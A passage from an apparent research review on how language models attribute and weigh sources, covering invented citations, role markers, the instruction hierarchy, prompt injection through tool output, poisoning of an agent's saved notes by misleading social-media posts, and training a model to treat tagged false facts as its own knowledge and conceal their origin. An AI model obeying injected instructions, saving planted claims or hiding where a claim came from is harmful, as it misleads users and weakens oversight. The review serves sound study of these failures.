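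Repeating the identifiers increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. This method also needed extra copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. Another method added less text by putting the identifier once at the end and training the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier, but this made every answer longer. As a side benefit, the model trained with repeated identifiers answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers.

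Citing real documents proved much harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, continued pretraining Qwen-2.5-7B on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, using titles as identifiers. When they added the title at the end of each passage, only 2.4% of the model's citations for questions about scientific papers were correct. Repeating the title after each fact raised this only to 2.5%. Khalifa's documents stated every fact in a fixed form, whereas questions about real papers often paraphrase or combine what the papers say.

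Huang and colleagues therefore had other models write exercises based on the documents. In some, the model was given a title and had to answer a question about that document, while in others it had to answer a question and include the title. This *active indexing* raised the proportion of correct citations for scientific papers to 32.6%. The answers themselves hardly improved, so the gain was almost entirely in source recall. The method required 2.75 billion tokens of generated text, seven times as much as the original documents.

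A separate test on the invented documents shows what the exercises added. The figures are how often the model's first choice of title was correct:

| What the model was given | Title at the end | Title at the end, repeated more often | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| Question and correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
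| Question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

More repetition made the model much better at naming a document it was shown, but no better at naming the source of a single fact. The exercises improved both. About 40% of the model's citations were correct even when many other titles were closer in meaning to the fact than the true one, so it was doing more than guessing a title that sounded right.

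Guessing explains much of the apparent source recall for Wikipedia. Without training on the documents, the same model gave supporting citations 20% of the time on Wikipedia questions, but under 1% on questions about scientific papers. A Wikipedia article's title is usually the name of its subject, so the model can often infer the title from the question, just as a person can guess that a toothbrush was in the bathroom.

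These experiments also suggest that the best place for a source's name depends on what the name is for. A name at the start can influence how the model learns the text that follows, as with Krasheninnikov's tags and the domain names that Gao's team used in pretraining. But it doesn't train the model to recall a source from a fact. For that, the name must come after the fact, and the training text must state the fact in varied forms.

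### Invented citations

Most chatbots have had no training of this kind, but they still give references when asked. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 93% for accuracy on the questions about scientific papers, yet none of its citations matched the right paper. The comparison is a little unfair, because Huang and colleagues couldn't restrict its output to real titles. Still, it had clearly learned a great deal from scientific writing but couldn't identify the sources.

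*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten commercial models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 of the references against scholarly databases. The share that were invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose predecessor invented 48.8%. These figures are probably slightly too high, because a later check of 75 references counted as invented found that 8 were real. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as most of the other models, so its lower rate may be partly due to giving only references it could reproduce reliably.

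The models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any. Naser concludes that asking for references causes models to invent them. A request does pressure the model to produce something, as Brown and Murphy's quota pressured their students, but it can't explain why the model lacks the right reference.

Models invent less about well-known works. Every model that Naser tested did worse when asked for recent references than for foundational ones, by 19 percentage points overall. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. They combined the names each model gave with the correct names and measured the share that didn't appear in both lists. This error exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones. Most papers are closer to the rarely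 cited kind, since half of the 1.9 million in the full collection had seven citations or fewer.

When Zhong and colleagues offered a choice of answers instead, the models did much better on the obscure papers, so many of the failures seem to come from poor retrieval rather than missing knowledge. Before an open model began its answer, probes could also detect how widely cited the paper was. Like the trace of training order, this signal indicates familiarity but doesn't identify a source.

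The strongest recent models invent far fewer citations in some fields. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and reported that the best almost never cited a section that didn't exist, even from memory. Two small models produced most of the invented sections. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented no sections or almost none, while models that rarely or never searched continued to invent them. But *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that invented references persisted in systems with web access. It also cites an audit of papers from three language-research conferences, in which the share containing invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

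Invented references resemble the errors that the source monitoring framework predicts, because a model, like a person, produces a source that would fit the claim. A person usually picks a wrong source that exists, but a model can attribute a nonexistent article to a real journal. Even a correct reference doesn't prove that the model remembers where it learned the claim. It may have learned a finding from a blog but cite the original paper because it separately learned that people cite that paper for the finding.

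Knowing where to find information is useful in itself. When Claude Fable 5 researched financial questions, 26.7% of the web pages it tried to open were on sites it had recalled without a search, according to *FrontierFinance* (2026). It often chose sensible sites, such as the American securities regulator's, but the addresses failed more often than those found by searching, partly because the model had invented some of them.

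### Does the model use the source it names?

Many chatbots now retrieve documents before answering and cite them in the answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether the cited documents had supplied the answers. They changed a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the changed fact, and on its weights if it repeated the original.

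Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify came from the model's weights rather than the passages provided. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers still carried a citation, about the same rate as answers that came from the passages. The researchers had replaced the original date in every passage, so each of these citations pointed to a text that gave a different date from the answer. A standard automated check, in which another model judges whether the passages support the claim, was no better than chance at finding these cases.

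The exact rates depend on the method. A 7-billion-parameter model relied on its weights 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by more than a century. Some answers may therefore have come from the weights only because the altered passage looked wrong. But whatever the true rate, the citations show that a model can name a source it did not use as readily as a source it did use.

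A model's activations may be a better guide to where an answer came from than its citations. Brink and colleagues used probes to tell whether an answer came from a model's weights or its context. Their best probe's score rose to about 0.96 out of 1 when they read the activations at the end of the answer's key name instead of at its first token. Answering from the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%, although using the right source didn't guarantee a correct answer.

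It is less clear whether models use traces from training. The *Fresh in Memory* experiments show that a model can learn to report when an alias appeared in its training, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't claim that models draw on this information in normal use. Training would reward a model for tracking recency if documents on the same topic tended to appear close together, since recent documents would then help predict the next ones. That explanation is unlikely if pretraining data arrive in random order. The researchers also ask whether a model that detected one implanted falsehood could use the trace to find others learned at the same time, but they did not test this.

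## Can a model keep track of who said what in a conversation?

A model's weights hold little record of where a claim came from, but during a conversation the context usually does. The software that runs a chatbot joins all the messages into one text, with *role markers* that show where each message starts and whose it is. The *system* message holds standing instructions from whoever set up the chatbot. Other messages come from the *user*, the *assistant* (the model) and *tools*, such as a browser that returns the text of a web page. If a user pastes in the forum post about the herbal tea, the markers show that it came from the user for as long as the message stays in the context. But a model that ignores the markers could mistake its own earlier guess for something the user told it, or obey a sentence on a web page as if the user had written it.

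### The human test, given to models

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of human reality monitoring, the ability to distinguish what one produced oneself from what came from outside. The model is given some pairs of related words in full and has to copy the second word. For other pairs, it is given only the first word and has to produce the second itself. It must then judge whether the second word was external or internal. The study tested six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama.

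In the first experiment, the question immediately followed each pair, and every model identified its own words 100% of the time. Supplied words were harder to identify. When the task took several turns, Llama 3.3 identified all of them correctly, but the basic 12-billion-parameter Gemma identified only 48%. Models also sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the one they were given, which made them much more likely to misjudge the source. That error is partly excusable, because the word they wrote was their own.

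The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the prompt was still in the context, so a model could check whether it contained the second word. A model that answered "internal" every time would also score 100% on its own words, and the small Gemma gave that answer for about half of the supplied words too.

In the second experiment, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs in one conversation before any questions about their sources. Without feedback, the models were now right about 76% of supplied words but only 38% of their own. Ranjan and colleagues see this reversal as consistent with the source monitoring framework, in which memories of outside events carry more perceptual detail. A bias towards answering "external" explains much of it more simply. The formula that separates memory from guessing in human experiments gives

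$$d = 0.763 + 0.385 - 1 \approx 0.15$$

On this rough estimate, the models identified the source of 15% of the words and guessed "external" for 72% of the rest. One version of Gemma misjudged all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated a standard measure of how well each model told the two sources apart, regardless of bias. A score of zero means the model could not tell them apart at all, and most models scored close to zero. Llama 3.3 scored about 2 in the shorter conversations, a score at which an unbiased judge would be right about 84% of the time.

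When the models were told after each answer whether they were right, the average gap closed, with accuracy at 57% for both kinds of word. But the small Gemma began to give systematically reversed answers, so it must have had some information about the source and attached the wrong label to it. Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate in the shorter conversations, but it was now more confident when wrong than when right.

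People who take similar tests do much better than chance but make mistakes, and they too tend to think that words they imagined came from an outside source. The resemblance may be superficial, because a person in such an experiment has to remember the list. For a model, the "delay" is only more text, and the earlier turns normally remain in the context with their role markers. A model that fails is more like someone who misreads a transcript than someone who has forgotten a conversation. However, the researchers left the maximum context length at their software's default setting. If longer conversations exceeded it, the earliest turns may have been cut off, and the model could not have referred back to them.

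We also can't infer much about today's best models from these results, because all six models tested date from 2024 or 2025 and most are small. Llama 4, the largest, did about as well as much smaller ones. Ranjan and colleagues suggest this is because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, but one such model is not enough to tell whether they are right.

### What a role marker changes inside a model

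In the word-pair test, a model can use the task itself as a clue to who produced a word. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, removed such clues by presenting each of 150 short, neutral descriptions as an assistant message, a user message and a system message, then asking the model who had written it. Each description had the same wording in all three roles, so the model could identify the writer only from the role marker and its formatting.

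In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant version differed from those for the other two versions, which were similar to each other. Seven of these 13 models could also identify the assistant messages as their own, and none of the other 12 could. If the internal difference and the ability to report it were unrelated, the chance of all seven being among the 13 would be 0.4%. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others. Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture showed no internal difference, so the difference must depend on training. Li and colleagues suspect that it develops when developers train models to work as agents, which have to distinguish their own actions from everything they read.

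A probe can show only that activations carry information, not that the model uses it, so the team also changed the activations. In six of the models that recognised their own messages, they found the few directions along which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. The models then almost stopped claiming these messages as their own. The reverse change made models claim user messages more often, though in some cases only slightly.

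The same changes to the activations also affected a game in which the model is never asked who wrote anything. The writer of one message says they have thought of a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it wrote that message, and make a guess if the user did. In models that could play the game correctly, the changes shifted the choice between guessing and waiting in the expected direction, so these models were using the message's role to decide what to do.

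Recognition depended partly on formatting. Qwen3.8's chat software adds an empty space for reasoning to each assistant message. When the researchers removed this space, the probability that the model identified its own message as its own fell from 79% to 10%, unless it could reason before answering.

### Giving roles different authority

Knowing who wrote a message is useful only if it affects what the model does with the message. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than text from users and third parties, and proposed training them to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages first, followed by messages from developers, users and tools, in that order. A model should follow a lower-ranking message only where it doesn't conflict with a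 higher-ranking one. It can use facts from a web page in its answer, but instructions on the page have no authority.

OpenAI trains models for this with conversations that contain conflicting instructions. For example, a high-ranking message might tell the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", while a lower-ranking one contains an attempt to make it write something else. A short program checks the answer, and the model earns a reward if it followed the higher-ranking instruction. The instructions are deliberately easy, so that failures come from following the wrong source rather than from the difficulty of the task.

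Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report in *IH-Challenge* that this training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's own tests, the model's score for putting developers above users rose from 83% to 95%, but its score for putting the system above developers stayed at 86%. The model also did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

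*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asked for something the system message had ruled out. In others, a tool returned text containing an instruction the user had not given. The table shows how often a selection of models followed the higher-ranking source.

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
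| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

On average, these models, several of which have since been replaced by newer ones, resisted 80% of the instructions in tool output to disclose information, but only 50% of those to change the form of the answer, such as its language. Both kinds came from a tool, so a model that went by the source alone would have ignored both. Many models seem to judge partly by how harmful an instruction looks. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, since it ignored every kind.

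Warnings about tool output helped some models. A detailed warning in the system message raised Grok 4.20's score from 31% to 89%, while Qwen 3's stayed at about 5%. The warning didn't label any particular sentence, so Grok could probably already tell tool output from other text but didn't act on the difference until reminded. Hovland and Kelman's listeners likewise went back to discounting what a distrusted speaker had said once someone reminded them who had spoken. The warning may also have made Grok more suspicious of instructions in general.

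Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used probes to find that how a text sounds can outweigh its role marker in a model's activations. This is compatible with the results of Li's team, who kept the wording constant and so did not test the two cues against each other. One difficulty may be that a role marker appears only at the edges of a message. Instructional Segment Embedding, a method mentioned in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), addresses this by adding trainable information about priority to the numbers that represent the input.

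A model can also register a conflict without giving the system message priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models and found that some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and some were unaffected by the role. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but a probe could predict from its activations which of the two it would follow. When the researchers shifted the activations in a suitable direction, the model followed the system message 53% of the time instead of 13%. They tested this on only four conflicts, all about things like format and style.

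### Did the answer come from the prompt or the weights?

A model's answer in a conversation may come from what it learned in training rather than from any of the messages. An early way to find out which it used was to make the two disagree. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave small models a false statement, such as that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, followed by an unfinished sentence about the same fact. A model that completed the sentence with "Japan" had used the prompt, while one that gave the answer it had learned in training had used its weights.

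The researchers trained linear probes to predict which would happen. They tested each probe on a type of fact that was not in its training data, so a probe trained on employers might be tested on religions. The best result was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. As a check, they also probed the first token of the prompt, before the model had reached the false part of the statement, and the probes did no better than chance, as expected.

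But every prompt contained a contradiction, so the probes may have detected how the model was resolving it rather than where the answer came from. Brink and colleagues avoided this problem by making only one source available at a time. Without retraining, their probes also correctly classified between 94% and nearly 100% of answers on two other sets of questions.

This transfer was easier than it sounds because only one set came with passages, which always contained the answer, so a probe could have succeeded just by detecting a passage. Brink and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant passages to questions that a model could already answer. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from the weights, so it was not just detecting passages.

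When an unrelated passage happened to contain the right answer, the linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance. Both had apparently learned to rely partly on whether the answer's words appeared in the prompt, the complex probe more than the linear one. But some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct. When a relevant passage and the weights could both supply an answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage. A model might also have picked up the answer from the unrelated passage, even though the researchers counted it as coming from the weights.

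These probes treat the whole prompt as one source. If a chatbot warns a user about the herbal tea, a probe might show that the warning came from the conversation, but it could not show whether the claim came from the user, a web page or one of the model's earlier replies.

### Making a model believe one part of the prompt

For most purposes, a model should distinguish text in its prompt from what it learned in training. In 2026, two researchers tried to remove this distinction for one marked part of the prompt. They wanted to test how a model behaves when it treats a false claim as true, without fine-tuning a new model for each claim.

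*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents that each followed a tag containing a fact and always agreed with it. The main version used about 1,000 facts, most of them with around 500 documents each. Some of the facts were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The researchers then put new false facts in the tag and gave the model tasks that depended on them. One fact was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one task was to plan a trip to Canada's capital that allowed for the altitude.

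The original model sometimes acted on such facts, but it usually mentioned that they came from the prompt. In one test, it acted on the false fact in 30% of its answers and did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. Training made the model more willing to accept such facts and more likely to present them as its own knowledge instead of saying where it had found them. In one case, the trained model invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the truth as outdated.

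The model believed the claim less strongly than a model fine-tuned on that particular claim, and it abandoned the claim more often when a user objected. It was also more likely to name the prompt as its source for supposed events from after its original training. It had learned nothing about these events in training, so the prompt was the only possible source.

The researchers also looked for hidden disbelief with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations partway through the network into the words they point towards. While the original model processed a false fact in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, they came up no more often for a false fact than for a true one. A further round of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. That round may simply have taught the model to keep quiet about the source, but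 the signs of disbelief had disappeared before then.

The trained model showed more signs of disbelief when false statements appeared in the system message without the tag than when the same statements appeared inside it, though still fewer than the original model did. It had learned to give one place in the prompt special authority over what it treated as true, much as OpenAI's training gives certain roles authority over what a model does.

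### Notes that lose their origin

Some agents keep notes from one conversation to use in the next. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that became popular in early 2026, writes notes to files and loads them when a new session starts. It also checks sources such as email and social media in the background. These checks run in the same session as its conversation with its owner, who may never see what it has read.

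Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, tested what happens when such an agent reads something false. They built a private copy of a social network for AI agents and had OpenClaw agents read misleading posts about software, investments or academic papers. Later the user asked the agent, with varying degrees of insistence, to save what it had learned. In a new session, the user gave it a task where the misleading claim was relevant.

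| User's request | False claim saved | Later answer misled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% |
| Request to review the session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% |

None of these requests mentioned the false claim. Letting the agent search the web lowered the highest rate of misled answers from 76% to 42%. When the false post was among 19 harmless ones, the agent saved the claim in at most 29% of runs and gave a misled answer in 18%. All the agents used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, which its developers have since changed.

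Zhang and colleagues compare the results to human failures of source monitoring and to the sleeper effect, in which a distrusted message becomes more persuasive over time. Their figures give this comparison some support. Agents were misled 47% of the time on average when the post they had just read was still in the context, compared with 76% after the most explicit request to save. Losing the source may have made the claim more persuasive. But asking an agent to save "useful findings" also encourages it to treat whatever it saves as useful. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to compare notes that name their source with otherwise identical notes that don't.

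Saving a claim also gives it more authority. The agent first reads the post as tool output, which has the least authority of any role, but OpenClaw loads saved notes into the system message, which has the most. In the next session, a stranger's claim can therefore have the same authority as the agent's own instructions, even if the model follows the hierarchy perfectly. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording the source of each note, but they didn't test this. It would help only if the agent considered the source when reading the note, and many of their agents were misled even while the original post was still in their context.

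## Do models give conflicting sources the weight they deserve?

A chatbot searching for information about the herbal tea might find a government page that calls it harmless and a forum post that says it weakens a drug. With both in its context, the model has to weigh one against the other. Researchers study this by giving models conflicting claims and varying who makes them, how often they appear or how well supported they look.

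### Which sources models favour

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about a single fact. One table might give Sarah Kim's birth date as October 1986 and the other as August 1987. Kim and the other subjects were fictional, so the models couldn't know the answer from training. The sources were also fictional, and included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers, named individuals and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

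Models have habits that have nothing to do with sources, such as favouring whichever table comes first. The researchers therefore showed each pair in both orders, with and without sources, and measured how much the sources changed the answer:

$$\text{preference} = P(\text{A's answer} \mid \text{sources named}) - P(\text{A's answer} \mid \text{no sources named})$$

If a model gives table A's answer a probability of 50% without sources and 65% when A comes from the registry and B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points.

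All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of them preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, but a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference. Such a ranking is only a rough guide since, as Schuster and colleagues point out, Hovland and Weiss's students trusted one individual, Oppenheimer, over a newspaper, *Pravda*.

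Most of the models were too confident that the tables settled the question. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 gave it a probability below 10%, even when neither table had a source. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence in longer answers. They gave three newer models 100 contested questions, along with documents that disagreed, and broke each answer into separate claims. For 51% to 54% of the claims on average, at least one document supported the claim and another contradicted it. A model could lower this figure by acknowledging both sides, but asking for a balanced answer changed it by less than two percentage points.

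### What models say about sources

A simpler way to study a model's preferences is to ask it which of two sources is more credible. Schuster and colleagues did this for 15 kinds of comparison in each of the 13 models, 195 cases in all. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference had the same direction as the preference in its answers about the tables, but was stronger. In 38, the two were opposed. For example, two models had favoured claims from younger people but named older people as more credible when asked.

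The difference in strength is partly to be expected, because a direct question gives the model only two names to consider, whereas the order of the tables can also affect which table it follows. The reversals are more serious, because a developer who tested these models only by asking them to rate sources would have got the direction wrong in about a fifth of the cases.

### Repetition against credibility

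Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could make models prefer a weak source over a stronger one. They set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways. The results table shows how much each presentation changed the models' average preference, compared with a single table from a single user.

| How the social media claim appeared | Change in preference (points) |
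|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two tables, from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table, from two different users | 6.2 |

Whenever the social media claim appeared in two tables, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The second table can add evidence only if it comes from a different user, yet the models responded much more to the repetition itself than to the additional user. Repetition even led most of them to favour a claim with no source over one from a named source.

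People make a related mistake, the *illusory truth effect*, in which they judge a statement more accurate if they have encountered it before. Schuster and colleagues cite research in which this effect outweighed the credibility of the source. But people in such experiments usually encounter the statement on separate occasions and may have forgotten the first, whereas the models were given both copies together, under the same username.

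An instruction to judge the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, which they tried on one small model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained it to answer as the original model would have if the repeated table had appeared only once:

$$\text{loss} = 0.2\,D(p_{\text{once}} \,\|\, q_{\text{once}}) + 0.8\,D(p_{\text{once}} \,\|\, q_{\text{repeated}})$$

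Here *p* is the original model's answer probabilities, *q* is the fine-tuned model's, and *D* measures how far apart they are. The term weighted 0.2 preserves the model's preferences between sources, and the term weighted 0.8 penalises the model for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The training used only newspapers and named people, but it also worked for government agencies and social media users. The training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repeating a social media claim from 33.2 points to 7.2. That is smaller than the model's 9.1-point preference for a government table over a single social media table, so repetition no longer reversed that preference on average. However, the model's preference for government tables over tables with no source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. The model may also have learned to give too little credit to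 a genuine second witness whose report looks like a copy. The researchers tested only multiple-choice questions about tables, without letting the models reason first.

### Crediting impossible statistics

A reader can also judge a source by the evidence it offers. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether six models check a source's statistics when other sources disagree with it. The models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a number, such as the percentage of customers a start-up keeps. In one version, a senior partner, a bank and a customer put it at 45% to 48%, while an analyst said 75%. Someone then asked each model for its best estimate.

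Sometimes the analyst gave only the number. In other versions, the analyst described a sensible method, alone or with valid or impossible statistics, or used technical jargon that didn't suit the task. The valid statistics included a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%, based on 2,400 accounts. The impossible version gave an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. For a simple sample of that size, the margin of error is about

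$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points. A margin of 0.03 points would require about eight million accounts. The researchers also wrote a scenario about advertising, where the analyst reported a p-value too small for the experiment to produce, and one about disease, where the analyst reported a correlation too high for such imprecise measurements.

They measured the analyst's influence by adapting the weight of advice, replacing the initial estimate with the other sources' average. If the others average 46% and the analyst says 75%, the analyst's influence on a model that answers 65% is 0.66.

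When nobody agreed with the analyst, a bare number or unsuitable jargon had little influence, while a sensible method had a lot. Adding valid statistics increased the method's influence further. Impossible statistics, which should have added nothing, added about 74% as much as valid ones. For example, if the method alone had an influence of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.47.

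Pradhan and Goley also showed the models the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted a review only if it identified the actual flaw. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the scenarios differed. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate. An equal share would be 25%.

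| Scenario | Flaw identified in review | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention scenario, where the flaw is easiest to see, Opus gave the impossible statistics no extra credit. In the advertising scenario, it rarely recognised the flaw, so it had little knowledge of it to apply. The disease scenario provides the best evidence that a model can recognise that a source is flawed and still give it credit. Most of the other models behaved similarly in that scenario, although GPT-5.4 identified the flaw in only 20% of its reviews.

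Some models noticed the problem during the chat but still endorsed the analyst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one interval "seems unrealistically precise for retention data", then recommended giving the analyst's figure significant weight. In the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible statistics 12% to 29% of the time, and still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those cases. Endorsing the analyst can be reasonable, because the method was sound and the other sources had described none, but it is harder to defend citing the impossible figure as a strength, as Opus did with the correlation in one answer.

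Probes on two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1, suggest that the models were responding more to suitable methods than to valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so it could score well only by finding something common to both. Probes for suitable methods scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, where 0.5 is chance, while probes for valid statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56.

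When the models read the analyst's message alone, the probes for valid statistics scored 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers interpret this to mean that the group chat suppresses a signal the models otherwise carry. But these averages count a probe that got every answer backwards as a success, and most of the probes involving the disease scenario did tend to get answers backwards. The models may have encoded particular oddities rather than invalidity in general. Even in the chat, a probe trained and tested within the retention scenario scored 0.995 in OLMo, though it may have detected only the unusual digits.

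The researchers also used causal tracing, which disrupts part of the input and then restores the model's activations layer by layer to find which ones affect the answer. In Qwen, the description of the analyst's work strongly affected the answer when the analyst was alone but hardly affected it when most sources agreed. Its effect was almost the same whether the statistics were valid or impossible. The tracing skipped the model's reasoning, so it can't show why reasoning failed to correct the mistake.

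### Did warnings make the models more careful?

Pradhan and Goley tried three warnings. The first, to think critically, had little effect on the models. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and the third was a checklist of the specific checks that would expose the flaws. The table shows the analyst's influence with impossible statistics, then with valid ones.

| Model | No warning | Told to verify | Checklist |
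|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

The researchers call the result blanket scepticism, because models that lost trust in impossible statistics also lost trust in valid ones. This likely happens because telling models to look for errors makes them find fault generally, as they did when they criticised every valid message in the reviews.

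The checklist did help the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones. Without a warning, valid statistics had at most 0.10 more influence than impossible ones. With the checklist, the difference grew in every model, to between 0.11 and 0.28. GPT-5.4 lost 0.22 of its trust in the impossible statistics and only 0.04 of its trust in the valid ones. But the checklist also made three of the models distrust sound evidence, and a user would rarely know in advance which checks to list.

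The chats sometimes also mentioned a source's personal interests, but this changed the analyst's influence by only about 0.02 on average. The physicians in Kesselheim's study, by contrast, clearly rated trials lower when drug companies had paid for them. But some of the chats' remarks about interests could have passed for recommendations. One supposed conflict of interest was that the analyst's model had predicted an earlier outbreak two weeks before official surveillance detected it.

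### Naming the better source without following it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models use a source's track record. In one of their 500 fictional cases, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and left the rest of the case unchanged. In separate conversations, they asked each model which observer had the better record and which location the evidence supported.

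If the first observer says "upper" and the second says "lower", the effect of the swap is

$$\Delta = P(\text{lower} \mid \text{second has better record}) - P(\text{lower} \mid \text{first has better record})$$

A model that always sides with the better observer scores 100 points, and one that never changes its choice scores 0. The researchers measured the effects of other features the same way. The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled cases.

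| Model | Named the better observer | Swapping records | Separate evidence | Time of event | Order in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 13.7 | 32.2 | 20.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8% | 0.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.8% | 4.7 | 0.9 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
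| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

"Separate evidence" is the effect of two reports being based on different original records instead of the same one. "Time of event" is the effect of a report describing noon instead of 8 a.m., when a trusted record already gave the position at 10 a.m. A negative figure for order means the model favoured the claim it read last. Two smaller Qwen models are missing because they mostly failed to answer in the required format.

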